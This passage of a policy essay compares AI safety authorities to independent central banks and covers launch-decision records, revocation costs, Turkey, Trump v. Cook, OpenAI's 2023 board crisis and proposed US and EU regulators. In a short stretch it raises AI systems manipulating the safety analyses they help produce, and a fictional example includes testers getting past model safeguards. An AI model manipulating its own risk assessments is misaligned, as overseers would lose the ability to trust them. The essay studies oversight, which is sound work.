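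GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. That would provide more current evidence than a six-week pilot. But even excellent assessors do not make the launch decision, so only the people who do can explain why a developer went ahead.

### A minimum record for a launch decision

A useful record could fit on two or three pages. The table lists its six parts, with a fictional example in which the safety authority at Larkfield, a developer, considers a model called Heron.

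| Part | What it should contain | Larkfield's record |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The exact decision and its date | May Larkfield release Heron to all paying customers on 2 March? |
| Evidence | Main results, known gaps, and who or what produced the results | Testers got past the cybersecurity safeguards in 12 of 400 attempts. Nobody tested tasks longer than a day. An older Heron model graded half of the tests. |
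| Vote | Each member's name and choice | Adeyemi, Brandt and Castro vote to release Heron to 5,000 vetted customers for 60 days. Dunn and Eriksen vote against. |
| Reasons | The claims that would change the decision if they were false | The majority expects Larkfield's monitors to detect serious misuse within an hour. |
| Dissent | Each dissenter's view, in their own words | Dunn would wait for tests of longer tasks. Eriksen would release Heron to everyone, because security teams need it now. |
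| Delayed release | What the authority is withholding, until when, and who can read it now | The authority withholds the 12 successful attacks until Larkfield fixes the flaws, for a year at most. An outside reviewer has read them. |

Larkfield publishes the record on the day of the launch. Forty days later, a vetted customer uses Heron to break into a supplier's network. The monitors take nine hours to notice, but the customer does no lasting damage.

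The decision looks fine if judged only by its outcome. The record shows that the majority's main reason was wrong, so the authority must insist on better monitors or find another reason before it extends the release. Dunn wanted more caution, but this incident does not support the worry about long tasks. Eriksen's plan would have given many more people access to a model with slow monitors. Disasters are too rare to reveal much about an authority's judgement, but its stated reasons can prove wrong much more often.

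A refusal needs a published record too, or nobody could tell a careful authority from one that blocks everything. Publishing the record immediately might reveal a secret product, so the authority could wait until the developer releases the model or six months have passed.

### Secrecy, lawsuits and conformity

Developers can reasonably object that publishing detailed test results would help attackers and competitors. The authority can withhold those details and still publish most of the record. The authority should decide what to withhold, because the developer's executives would be tempted to remove whatever made the launch look bad. An outside reviewer should be able to tell the public whether the missing parts would change a reader's conclusion, as METR could for its review of automated research. After a year, the test results will have lost much of their commercial value, but some attacks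 may still work on newer models. In that case, the authority could renew the restriction and explain why.

Legal liability is a harder problem. If a dissenter warned of the harm that later occurred, the victims' lawyers would quote the warning in court. The developer's lawyers would therefore advise members to write as little as possible. But keeping no record gives limited protection, because courts can demand emails and testimony. A record of careful reasoning may also help a developer show that it took reasonable precautions.

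American law bars people who sue for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, although they can still use the underlying facts. Similar protection for a safety authority's records would encourage frankness, but would make it harder for victims to prove that the company had been warned. A better compromise would protect members from personal liability but leave the company liable. The company might still press members to be discreet, so members would also need secure terms of office.

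The evidence from 1993 suggests that publicity could make members more reluctant to disagree. To limit this, members could write down their provisional votes and reasons before they meet, and the chair could speak last. They would then debate without a transcript and write their final reasons afterwards. Anyone who changed their mind would have to explain why, which would make it harder to go along with the others without giving a reason.

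The authority could also publish members' views without their names, as the European Central Bank does. But outsiders then could not see which members gave way whenever a launch was worth a lot of money. Publishing names at once seems better if members have fixed terms and executives cannot dismiss them. If executives can easily retaliate, delaying the names until the members' terms end would be safer.

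### Whether overseers can judge the reasons

Publishing reasons achieves little if readers cannot tell good reasons from bad. Rost uses Mark Bovens's division of accountability into three parts: others can see what an institution does, demand a justification, and impose consequences if it performs badly. All three require someone who can assess the institution's work. Rost argues that if an institution were far more capable than its overseers, several safeguards would weaken together because they all rely on this ability.

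Central banks already know more about monetary policy than the politicians who question them, but a parliamentary committee can consult other economists and compare the bank's forecasts with what happened. Rost is mainly concerned with a hypothetical superintelligent authority, and people would have no such help in questioning it. A safety authority of human experts would be much more like a central bank.

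Some of the evidence these experts use may still come from AI systems. Anthropic warns in its policy that, at one threshold, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate it. The company said in November that it had met this threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already includes Claude's review of the assessment of misalignment risk. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it is weak evidence of safety if overseers cannot check it themselves.

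Suppose that one in five safety reports has a serious flaw, and that overseers never object to a sound one. If they notice 90% of the flaws, a report they approve has about a 2% chance of being seriously flawed. If they notice only 10%, the chance is still 18%, barely below the 20% before they read it. A developer could estimate its overseers' detection rate by occasionally giving them a practice report containing a serious error. If they usually missed the error, they would need expert staff more than they needed longer reports.

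Published reasons can partly make up for weak overseers, because other people can read them too. A part-time director might not notice that a test measures the wrong thing, but a researcher at another organisation might. Outsiders can check the evidence only if it is published in enough detail, so redactions do more damage when the official overseers lack expertise.

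## What stops the delegator from taking the power back

A safety authority can lose its powers even if it publishes good reasons for every decision, because whoever set it up may be able to abolish it. Central banks face the same danger, since a government that hands over control of interest rates can usually take it back. The government will most want to do so when the bank is resisting the pressure it was meant to resist.

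### Why delegation might only move the problem

In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, McCallum objected that contracts like Walsh's "merely relocate" the motive for breaking a promise. A government that relies on a trustworthy banker instead of a contract has the same motive. Once employers and workers have agreed on wages, it could replace the banker with someone who chooses inflation of 1.33%. If the government loses nothing by doing this, people will foresee it and expect 2% inflation whatever the banker promises, so the country is no better off than if the government had set interest rates itself.

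Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, added a cost of revocation to the model. The government announces a penalty tᵃ for each point of inflation, as in Walsh's contract, but can switch to a different penalty t once wages are agreed. Switching costs it ½φ(t − tᵃ)², where φ (phi) measures how costly changes are. Rotondi (2000), in a reply also called *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, restates the result. In the notation used here, inflation is

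π = λk / (1 + φ(1 + λ)²).

If φ is zero, the whole inflation bias returns. If φ is 1, the government in the example announces a penalty of 2.31, cuts it to 1.38 after the wage round, and ends up with inflation of 0.62%. However large φ is, some inflation remains, because the government loses almost nothing by making a small first cut in the penalty.

Jensen also found that revocation costs make it harder for a government to keep its promise through reputation alone. The table assumes, as before, that people withdraw their trust for one period after a breach.

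| Cost of changes (φ) | Inflation without reputation | Gain from breaking a promise of zero | Loss from one period of distrust | Lowest discount factor that sustains zero inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

With a φ of 1, the government gains less from breaking its promise, but it also loses much less from being distrusted, because inflation would stay fairly low anyway. So delegation helps an impatient government and can harm a patient one. A minister with a discount factor of 0.57 cannot sustain zero inflation in any of these cases, and delegation with a φ of 1 lowers the loss from 6 to 4.62. A government with a discount factor of 0.75 could have sustained zero inflation by itself, with a loss of 4, but cannot after delegating.

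### When a cost of revocation is enough

These results depend on small changes carrying only a small penalty. If every change, large or small, instead carries the same fixed penalty, like the one for using an escape clause, then a penalty above 1.33 protects a banker whom people trust, and a penalty above 3 protects even one whom they doubt.

Dismissing a central bank governor is an all-or-nothing act that everybody sees. A government can also interfere gradually, through a private phone call, a slightly smaller budget or a slightly more compliant appointment, and face few consequences. A central bank law can therefore be good at preventing dismissals but poor at preventing gradual interference.

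Economists still disagree about how strong the objection is. Bilbiie (2006) finds that revocation costs solve the problem only if the government is infinitely averse to changing the bank's contract. Rotondi replies that Jensen ignored the central banker's own reputation. If the bank announces an inflation target and people believe it will hit that target whatever the government does, high but finite revocation costs can be enough. Driffill and Rotondi, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, also conclude that delegation lets more economies sustain zero inflation.

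Other economists pointed out that people can often see the terms of a delegation more easily than they can judge a policy. Jensen answered that the benefit then comes from transparency, which the models assume, rather than from delegation. He is right about the models, but a published law is easier to check than a minister's reasons for an interest rate. This advantage disappears if the government makes side deals, and Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff warned that it could secretly compensate a central banker for the penalty.

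### What makes revocation costly

Having to repeal a law slows down a government that wants to take power back from its central bank. Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, argue that political institutions can delay a change to the bank's contract, reduce the gain from it or prevent it. Persson and Tabellini noted in 1997 that making the change has to be difficult only for as long as existing wage agreements last. If wages are fixed for a year and repealing the law takes 18 months, everyone will have agreed on new wages before the government can surprise them with inflation.

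A similar delay would protect a safety authority less well. A 90-day notice period for removing its members would be longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and Astra's launch. But a researcher who joined a company because of its safety promises, or a legislature that dropped a bill because of them, cannot renegotiate in 90 days, so the notice would mainly give them time to object.

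A delegator can also take power back by letting an authority's mandate expire. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) recounts how the first two national banks of the United States ended. Congress let the first bank's charter expire in 1811, and in 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to extend the second bank's charter. Jackson only had to block a new law to get rid of the bank. The Federal Reserve's charter has no end date, so a president who wanted to abolish it would need Congress to act. End dates are useful for exceptions to a rule, but they put the authority that enforces the rule at risk.

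People who benefit from low inflation may also defend the bank. Posen thought the financial sector's support mattered more than the law. Professional norms help too, because economists and former officials protest when a government breaks them. Janet Yellen, a former head of the Federal Reserve, called the attempt to remove Lisa Cook "profoundly dangerous". Investors can also sell a government's bonds within minutes, which raises the interest rate the government has to offer on new debt. The governments of Turkey and the United States have recently tested these defences.

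### Turkey's governors

Turkey's move to a presidential system in 2018 let President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appoint and dismiss the central bank governor by decree. In July 2019 he dismissed Murat Çetinkaya, who had kept the main interest rate at 24%. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut the rate to 8.25% within a year. Erdoğan replaced him with Naci Ağbal in November 2020, when the lira was at a record low. Ağbal raised the rate from 10.25% to 19%, and Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after the last increase.

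The lira fell by as much as 15% when trading resumed, and ended the day about 8% lower. Erdoğan did not reverse his decision. Ağbal's successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, cut the rate from 19% to 14% in the last four months of 2021 although inflation was rising. The lira lost about 44% of its value against the dollar that year, and official inflation peaked at over 85% in October 2022. Energy prices were pushing up inflation in most countries, but very few came close to that rate.

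After winning re-election in May 2023, Erdoğan let a new economic team raise the central bank's interest rate from 8.5% to 50% by March 2024. Turkey changed central bank governors five times between July 2019 and February 2024, about once a year, which is similar to Argentina's turnover between 1950 and 1989.

Investors reacted to Ağbal's dismissal about as quickly and severely as they could have, but the prospect of that reaction had not deterred Erdoğan. He had long maintained that high interest rates cause inflation, so he may not have expected lower rates to do much harm. The threat of a market reaction deters only leaders who expect the harm and care about it. His belief also makes Turkey an imperfect test of McCallum's argument, which concerns governments that understand the consequences.

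### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

American law lets the president remove a Federal Reserve governor only "for cause". On 20 August 2025, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Fed. President Trump called for her resignation within half an hour and announced her dismissal five days later. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook denied the accusation and sued, and a district court let her stay in office while the case continued.

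On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court refused by 5 votes to 4 to lift that order. It held that courts can review whether a president has cause, that "cause" sets a "substantial threshold", and that Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to respond. The majority reasoned that otherwise any past misstep could become a pretext for removal, and governors would have this in mind when they voted. Congress could still let the president remove governors at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) adds that Congress could instead restrict removal to specific listed grounds. On the same day, the court removed for-cause protection from most other independent agencies.

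The ruling did not decide whether the accusation, if true, would justify removing Cook. Trump promised to "take appropriate action immediately" (Mueller, *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor*, 2026). In October, the White House set up a committee of inquiry. Its members are Trump's chief economic adviser and two other Trump appointees (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). On 6 November, both sides asked the judge to put the lawsuit on hold (Raw Story, *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook*, 2026). Cook's lawyers later called the committee a façade and said she would not attend its hearing. She was still a governor in early December 2026. The committee had scheduled the hearing for 14 December (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing'*, 2026).

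The law has kept Cook in office for more than 15 months since the president announced her dismissal. But she has spent those months defending herself, and her colleagues have seen what can happen to a governor the president wants to replace. One more vote for the president's side would have kept her out of office during the lawsuit.

Trump could also lawfully change the Fed's leadership by waiting for Jerome Powell's term as chairman to end and then appointing Kevin Warsh. That avoided most of the drawbacks of a dismissal, but it did not give him control over interest rates, as the increase in September 2026 showed.

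### How investors reacted

Financial markets reacted much more strongly to some of these events than to others. In July 2025, reports that Trump was about to fire Powell sent the S&P 500 share index down 0.6% before Trump denied them, according to Fortune (2025). Investors also sold longer-term bonds, and yields only partly returned to their earlier level after Trump said he had "no plans" to remove Powell, according to Quartz's *Wall Street begs Trump*.

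Cook's attempted dismissal a month later moved markets less. *How much do investors really care about Fed independence?* reports that the yield on 30-year government bonds rose by 0.03 percentage points the next day, while share prices closed higher. On $1 trillion of new 30-year debt, that rise would add $300 million a year to the government's interest bill, far too little to deter it.

In January 2026, the Justice Department sought to investigate Powell over his testimony about a building renovation. Econbrowser's *Bond Yields and Dollar and Odds on Powell* (2026) shows the ten-year yield rising and the dollar falling. On the betting site Kalshi, the implied chance that Powell would leave early rose from 8% to 16.5%. It fell back to about 8% after objections from a few Republican senators and the fall in bond prices led the White House to retreat slightly. A judge later threw out the subpoenas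 and the department dropped the case, as Rugaber (2026) recounts in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up...*

A small market reaction might mean that investors do not value independence, or that they expect the courts, the Senate or the president's own caution to preserve it. The second explanation is more reassuring, but if investors hold on to their assets because they expect the president to back down, he has less reason to do so.

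Political pressure can even shift market interest rate expectations slightly in the direction a government wants. In *Jawboning the Fed*, Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026) used language models to find public political pressure on the Fed in Reuters reports from 1988 to 2025. Each instance of pressure for looser policy lowered near-term interest rate expectations by about 0.01 percentage points, equivalent to a 4% higher chance of a rate cut at the next meeting. The effect disappeared for horizons beyond three months, and market measures of expected inflation did not move. The effect was larger when the Fed's board was politically aligned with the administration, so investors apparently thought appointments mattered.

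It was also larger outside Trump's presidencies than during them. Baretti and colleagues conclude that investors expected easier policy without losing faith in the inflation target. If so, bond markets are a weak defence against ordinary pressure. They may work better against an open attack, as in July 2025, although that threat lasted only about an hour.

Markets can also protect the Fed indirectly. The Supreme Court unusually released the Cook ruling together with the one on other agencies. Thomas Berry of the Cato Institute, a think tank, suggests in Courthouse News' *With Fed independence on the line, Supreme Court left no room* that the chief justice may have wanted to spare investors half an hour of uncertainty. Pressure on the Fed's members can also backfire. Some analysts told Fortune (2026) that the investigation of Powell made rate cuts less likely, because the Fed's rate-setting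 committee would want to show it was following the data.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had full legal power to do this. It controlled the company, and the investors had no right to replace its members.

Within three days of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Altman returned as chief executive five days after the board fired him. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only Adam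 D'Angelo kept his seat.

In the inflation model, the government suffers if it overrides the central bank. At OpenAI, the board suffered for using its own power, while the people who forced it to retreat mostly gained. The board's legal independence did not help, because the company could not operate without its staff and Microsoft's computers. A central bank is in a much stronger position because its staff cannot take the currency to a competitor.

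The staff revolt over OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 does not show that staff would revolt against a delay for safety reasons. A review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. The board gave almost no public details, so employees had little reason to take its side. A board that published clear evidence of a danger might have kept more support. OpenAI's later agreements with two attorneys general make its safety committee harder to abolish but do not stop employees from leaving.

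### The dispute over the Preparedness Team

Delegated powers can also disappear without a confrontation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness Team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Different senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before a public share offering.

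OpenAI responded, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks, but they disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a Preparedness Team. Constantin argues that no single team now has an overview of all the risks, but Jain may provide one, and specialists inside the research teams might notice dangers sooner. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to know whether anyone below Jain still combines the evidence on different risks, whether the staff have as much time and computing power as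 before, and whether they can warn the Safety Advisory Group without approval from research managers.

Whatever the answer, the reorganisation needed no public vote, and outsiders learned about it from a newspaper. The change resembles the small ones in Jensen's model, each of which has very little downside for the delegator. A developer could increase the downside by promising to publish any change in the safety staff's reporting lines, budget or access before it takes effect.

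### Who would defend a safety authority

Inflation directly costs bondholders money, and a government has to keep borrowing from them. No group has quite the same relationship with an AI developer. The table gives a rough judgement, based on incentives, of how each group would behave if a developer moved to weaken its safety authority just before a launch.

| Group | Likely push before a launch | How quickly it can act |
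|---|---|---|
| Staff | Towards launching if they own shares, although some would resign in protest | Days |
| Customers | Towards launching, unless they expect a failure to hurt them | Weeks or months |
| Investors | Usually towards launching, unless they fear a scandal or a lawsuit | Minutes if the shares trade publicly |
| Insurers | Towards caution, but only about losses they would have to cover | Usually at the yearly renewal |
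| Attorneys general | Towards caution, if they hear about the problem | Months or years |

The groups that can act fastest mostly gain from a launch, while those that favour caution are slow to act. Staff are the most important exception. They are hard to replace and many joined because they cared about safety, so a mass resignation in defence of the authority could be as powerful as the revolt of 2023. But employees with large shareholdings have a reason to stay quiet. Investors are not always impatient for a launch, since Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a delay in November 2026.

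Insurers have the right motive, but it is too weak because their policies limit how much they can lose. Suppose a launch has a 1 in 200 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and the developer's policy pays out at most $1 billion. The insurer's expected loss is $5 million, so it might raise the premium by a little more than that. The increase would hardly matter to a developer that expects to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from the launch.

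A developer that wanted to bind itself could create something closer to a bond market by borrowing on terms that penalize interference with the safety authority. Its interest rate would rise if it removed a member without cause, cut the authority's budget or launched a model the authority had rejected. On $50 billion of debt, a one-percentage-point increase would cost $500 million a year. Lenders would have a reason to enforce the clause because they would receive the money, whereas a developer and its safety head might both prefer to ignore a penalty in the head's contract.

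The loan clause would need an outside trustee to decide whether a breach had occurred, and it would not cover informal pressure. The extra interest would also have to exceed what the developer expected to gain from a breach, which could be difficult if the developer thought one launch would decide the race between companies. The developer could escape the clause by repaying the debt early, unless the loan made early repayment expensive too.

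## An independent authority outside the developer

Loan terms and safety committees bind one developer at a time, and only a developer that wants to be bound will adopt them. A government could instead give an authority outside the developers the power to block launches. Unelected officials would then decide what large companies may release, so this authority would need a stronger justification than a committee a company chooses for itself.

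### Which decisions unelected officials should make

Expertise alone is not enough of a justification. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, points out in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that experts could publish advice and leave the decisions to politicians. He thinks the best reason to insulate officials is that they can commit to a goal the public supports when politicians cannot. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the conditions from his 2018 book, *Unelected Power*. After wide public debate, a legislature should insulate an agency from daily politics only if:

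- it can specify the agency's goal;
- society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost;
- the government has trouble committing itself to a settled policy;
- there is good reason to expect the agency's instruments to work, and outside experts can judge them;
- the agency will not have to make big choices about who gains and loses, about society's values, or about who holds political power;
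- the legislature can oversee the agency properly;
- society can give officials enough prestige that they want to stick to the goal.

Governments, as well as developers, face a commitment problem in AI safety. A government that announces strict standards will be tempted to waive them when a foreign rival catches up. In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. A month later, a Chinese company released a model that rivalled theirs. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

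The goal is harder to specify. Tucker warns that committing to something vague is "hardly commitment at all". For financial stability, he suggests that legislators set a limit on how often they would tolerate a crisis like that of 2008. They could set a similar limit for AI disasters, but a few years without one would not show whether the authority was meeting it. Money and Banking notes that bank supervisors are harder to monitor than rate-setters because they rely on confidential information about individual firms. A safety authority would be more like a bank supervisor in this way. Tucker's example for banks suggests a partial solution. Instead of just telling banks to be prudent, a law can require capital of at least a stated percentage of assets, which anyone with the accounts can check. A safety law could similarly require particular tests, monitoring and staged releases.

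Such requirements are useful only if the tests work. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models and that expertise is increasingly concentrated in private companies. Preferences are not very stable either. Most people want to avoid a catastrophe, but they disagree about how much progress to give up to avoid one, and the Trump administration went from a hands-off policy to intervening twice in one summer.

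Launch decisions also favour some firms over others. Gadinis (2026) recounts in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted its most capable model to a small group of cybersecurity partners. If an authority had ordered this, it would have decided which firms could strengthen their defences first. A legislature could reduce the problem by limiting the authority to catastrophic risks and writing the early-access rules itself.

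By Tucker's standards, the need for credible commitment is a strong reason for insulation, but the difficulty of measuring safety weakens the case. This supports giving an authority narrow powers, such as delaying a launch until the developer completes certain checks, more than it supports letting the authority decide how much risk society should accept.

### Officials and politicians as decision-makers

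In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alesina and Tabellini compare officials and politicians by what motivates them. In their model, a result depends on the decision-maker's effort, ability and luck, and outsiders see only the result. A politician wants a result good enough for re-election and gains nothing from a better one. An official wants a reputation for ability among other professionals, so every improvement in the result helps.

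Let s² be the variance of ability and n² the variance of luck. If re-election and professional reputation are equally valuable, the official's reward for a little extra effort is

s² / (s² + n²),

and the politician's is

1 / √(2π(s² + n²)).

Each works until the burden of more effort equals this reward. With s² and n² both at 1, the reward is 0.50 for the official and 0.28 for the politician. If ability is more uncertain, with s² at 4, the rewards become 0.80 and 0.18. The official's reward rises because results can do more to change opinions of their ability, while the politician's falls because re-election depends more on things effort cannot change.

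In Alesina and Tabellini's formulas, luck discourages the official faster than the politician, although they conclude that luck by itself favours neither because it discourages both. When the variance of ability (s²) is 1 and the variance of luck (n²) is 9, the official's reward for effort is 0.10 and the politician's is 0.13, so the politician works harder. In AI safety, it is very uncertain who has good judgement, and outcomes depend heavily on luck. Besides keeping an insulated authority honest, audits and published reasons would therefore be needed for its members to earn the professional reputation that is supposed to motivate them.

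In a companion paper, Alesina and Tabellini find that politicians are the better choice when flexibility is valuable and time inconsistency is unlikely, when losers need compensation, and when vested interests have little at stake. AI developers have much at stake and face time inconsistency, which are reasons to give safety decisions to officials, although the technology also changes quickly, which is a reason to leave them with politicians. Alesina and Tabellini also find that politicians prefer to keep decisions about who gains and loses, because such decisions help them build winning coalitions. A government might therefore be willing to delegate testing models but keep the decision about which ones may launch.

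### What an outside authority gains and loses

An authority with power over every developer can delay them all at once, so none loses customers to rivals by waiting. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-wide standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

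A developer also cannot dismiss an outside authority, cut its budget or reorganise its staff. It would have to persuade the government to do so. McCallum's problem then applies to the government, which may also want the launch, for economic growth or military advantage. But changing the law is slower and more public than changing a company's reporting lines.

The main disadvantage of an outside authority is that it knows less than the developer's own staff. Developers currently give outsiders access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Suppose a company's safety staff recognise 90% of dangerous launches but give in to pressure in half of those cases, so they stop 45%. Outsiders who recognise only 60% but give in in a tenth of those cases stop 54%. If poor access cut the outsiders' detection rate to 45%, they would stop only about 40%, fewer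 than the insiders. A law that creates an outside authority therefore needs to guarantee its access and should protect employees who tell the authority what they know.

An outside authority is also likely to be slower. Hassabis wants developers to share models up to 30 days before release, which is slightly longer than OpenAI took to launch Astra after its first warning. That delay may be worthwhile, but a review just before release comes too late for dangers that arise during development, as in the Hugging Face incident. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that internal models are often a developer's most capable and among the least regulated, because product rules apply mainly at release.

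### What the Supreme Court left possible

In the United States, an outside authority would also struggle to be independent of the president. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has five members with seven-year terms. By law, the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, President Trump fired two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their continued service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities".

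In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that the protection was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The court overruled a 1935 decision that Congress had relied on when it created other independent agencies.

The ruling would almost certainly apply to an authority that could block launches. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court treated carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties as executive power. The court's examples were making binding rules, deciding cases and suing in federal court.

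The Federal Reserve kept its protection from presidential control in the case about Lisa Cook because the court saw it as a successor to the first two national banks, which had the same independence. The Congressional Research Service suggests that other agencies might need similar precedents from the country's founding era. An AI authority has no obvious precedent of this kind. Congress could try placing it inside the Federal Reserve, but the exception rests on the Fed's historical role, which never included testing AI models.

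Congress can still make interference harder. It could require Senate approval for appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority vote. The effect of such rules depends on what happens if the authority does nothing. Suppose an authority has five members and needs four present to act. If developers need its approval to launch, a president who fires two members stops every launch until the Senate confirms a replacement. If developers may launch unless the authority objects, firing the same two members lets every launch go ahead. A supermajority rule likewise makes launches harder to approve under the first system and harder to block under the second.

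Other arrangements avoid the ruling but limit the regulator's power or independence. Congress might be able to protect members of a body that only tests models developers volunteer and publishes the results, because the court left open what happens to offices without executive power, but that body could not stop a launch. A private regulator would need government supervision. In 2024, a federal appeals court barred FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers, from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had reviewed the decision.

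States may have more freedom. The ruling concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution, so it does not prevent California from giving a state authority fixed terms and protection from the governor. Developers would probably challenge such an authority in court if it blocked launches nationwide, and Congress could override it. But many of the largest developers are based in California, so state law could cover their internal work as well as their products.

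### The American proposals

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026), a law professor, proposes a five-member commission that could investigate, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. He is undecided about whether it should license models or charge AI companies to fund it. He wants the commission to be independent but doubts that Congress can make it so. He suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. Courts would not enforce this promise, but the public would see if the president broke it.

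The FINRA model has had the widest support among developers. FINRA is industry-funded, and the SEC oversees it. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models voluntarily at first, and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk praised the plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain: AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei all favour testing by an outside body that could limit access to dangerous models.

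Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for the Trump administration. In July, Claims Journal reported that the new body would answer to the SEC, but that its funding and the SEC's exact role were unclear. By September, Gadinis was describing a version that answered to a Treasury official. Hassabis had wanted the body to start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In early December, the White House's SI Force, a task force on superintelligence, took a much smaller step by giving developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

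Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks any federal regulator would end up working for the president. He prefers a private board that writes safety standards, with independent auditors to check that developers follow them. His model is international accounting. The profession set up its own standards committee in 1973 and kept control of it until the SEC refused to recognise its rules. A new board replaced the committee in 2001. Its full-time members gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has had a veto over appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

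The board also owed much of its independence to a government agency, the SEC, which made reform a condition of recognition. Private boards still face political pressure. In 1994, the US Senate voted 88 to 9 to condemn a plan by the US accounting board to make companies count stock options as an expense. The board backed down and did not impose the rule for another decade. A standards board would also need someone else to stop a developer that failed an audit.

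Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills before Congress in December. Each would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, test advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in how they would do it:

- The FRONTIER Act relies on private verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
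- The MONITOR Act also relies on private verifiers, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. The government would set the safety standards and could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

In September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate to ensure that government, not companies, set binding standards. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to this. It would also do the most to give an outside authority the knowledge it lacks, and it covers internal use. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. All three bills leave the final decision with a department whose head the president can fire.

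### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has an outside authority that can intervene in a model's release. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

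Developers do not need the Commission's approval before a launch, so the Commission resembles the authority in the earlier example that must object in time. It also has limited influence over internal use. The Act imposes some duties during development, but Mehta notes that tools a developer never intends to sell remain largely outside any formal regime.

The table compares the Commission with the American proposals. Italics mark defaults under American law where a proposal does not clearly set a different rule.

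| Authority | Appointment | Removal | Funding | Power to block | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | *President, with the Senate's consent* | *President, at will*, subject to a voluntary promise | Possibly AI companies | Emergency orders; possibly licences | Courts |
| Hassabis's standards body | Board to include independent experts and open-source representatives; appointer unsettled | Unsettled | AI companies | Voluntary reviews at first, later a condition of US release | Unsettled; FINRA's rulings go to the SEC, then the courts |
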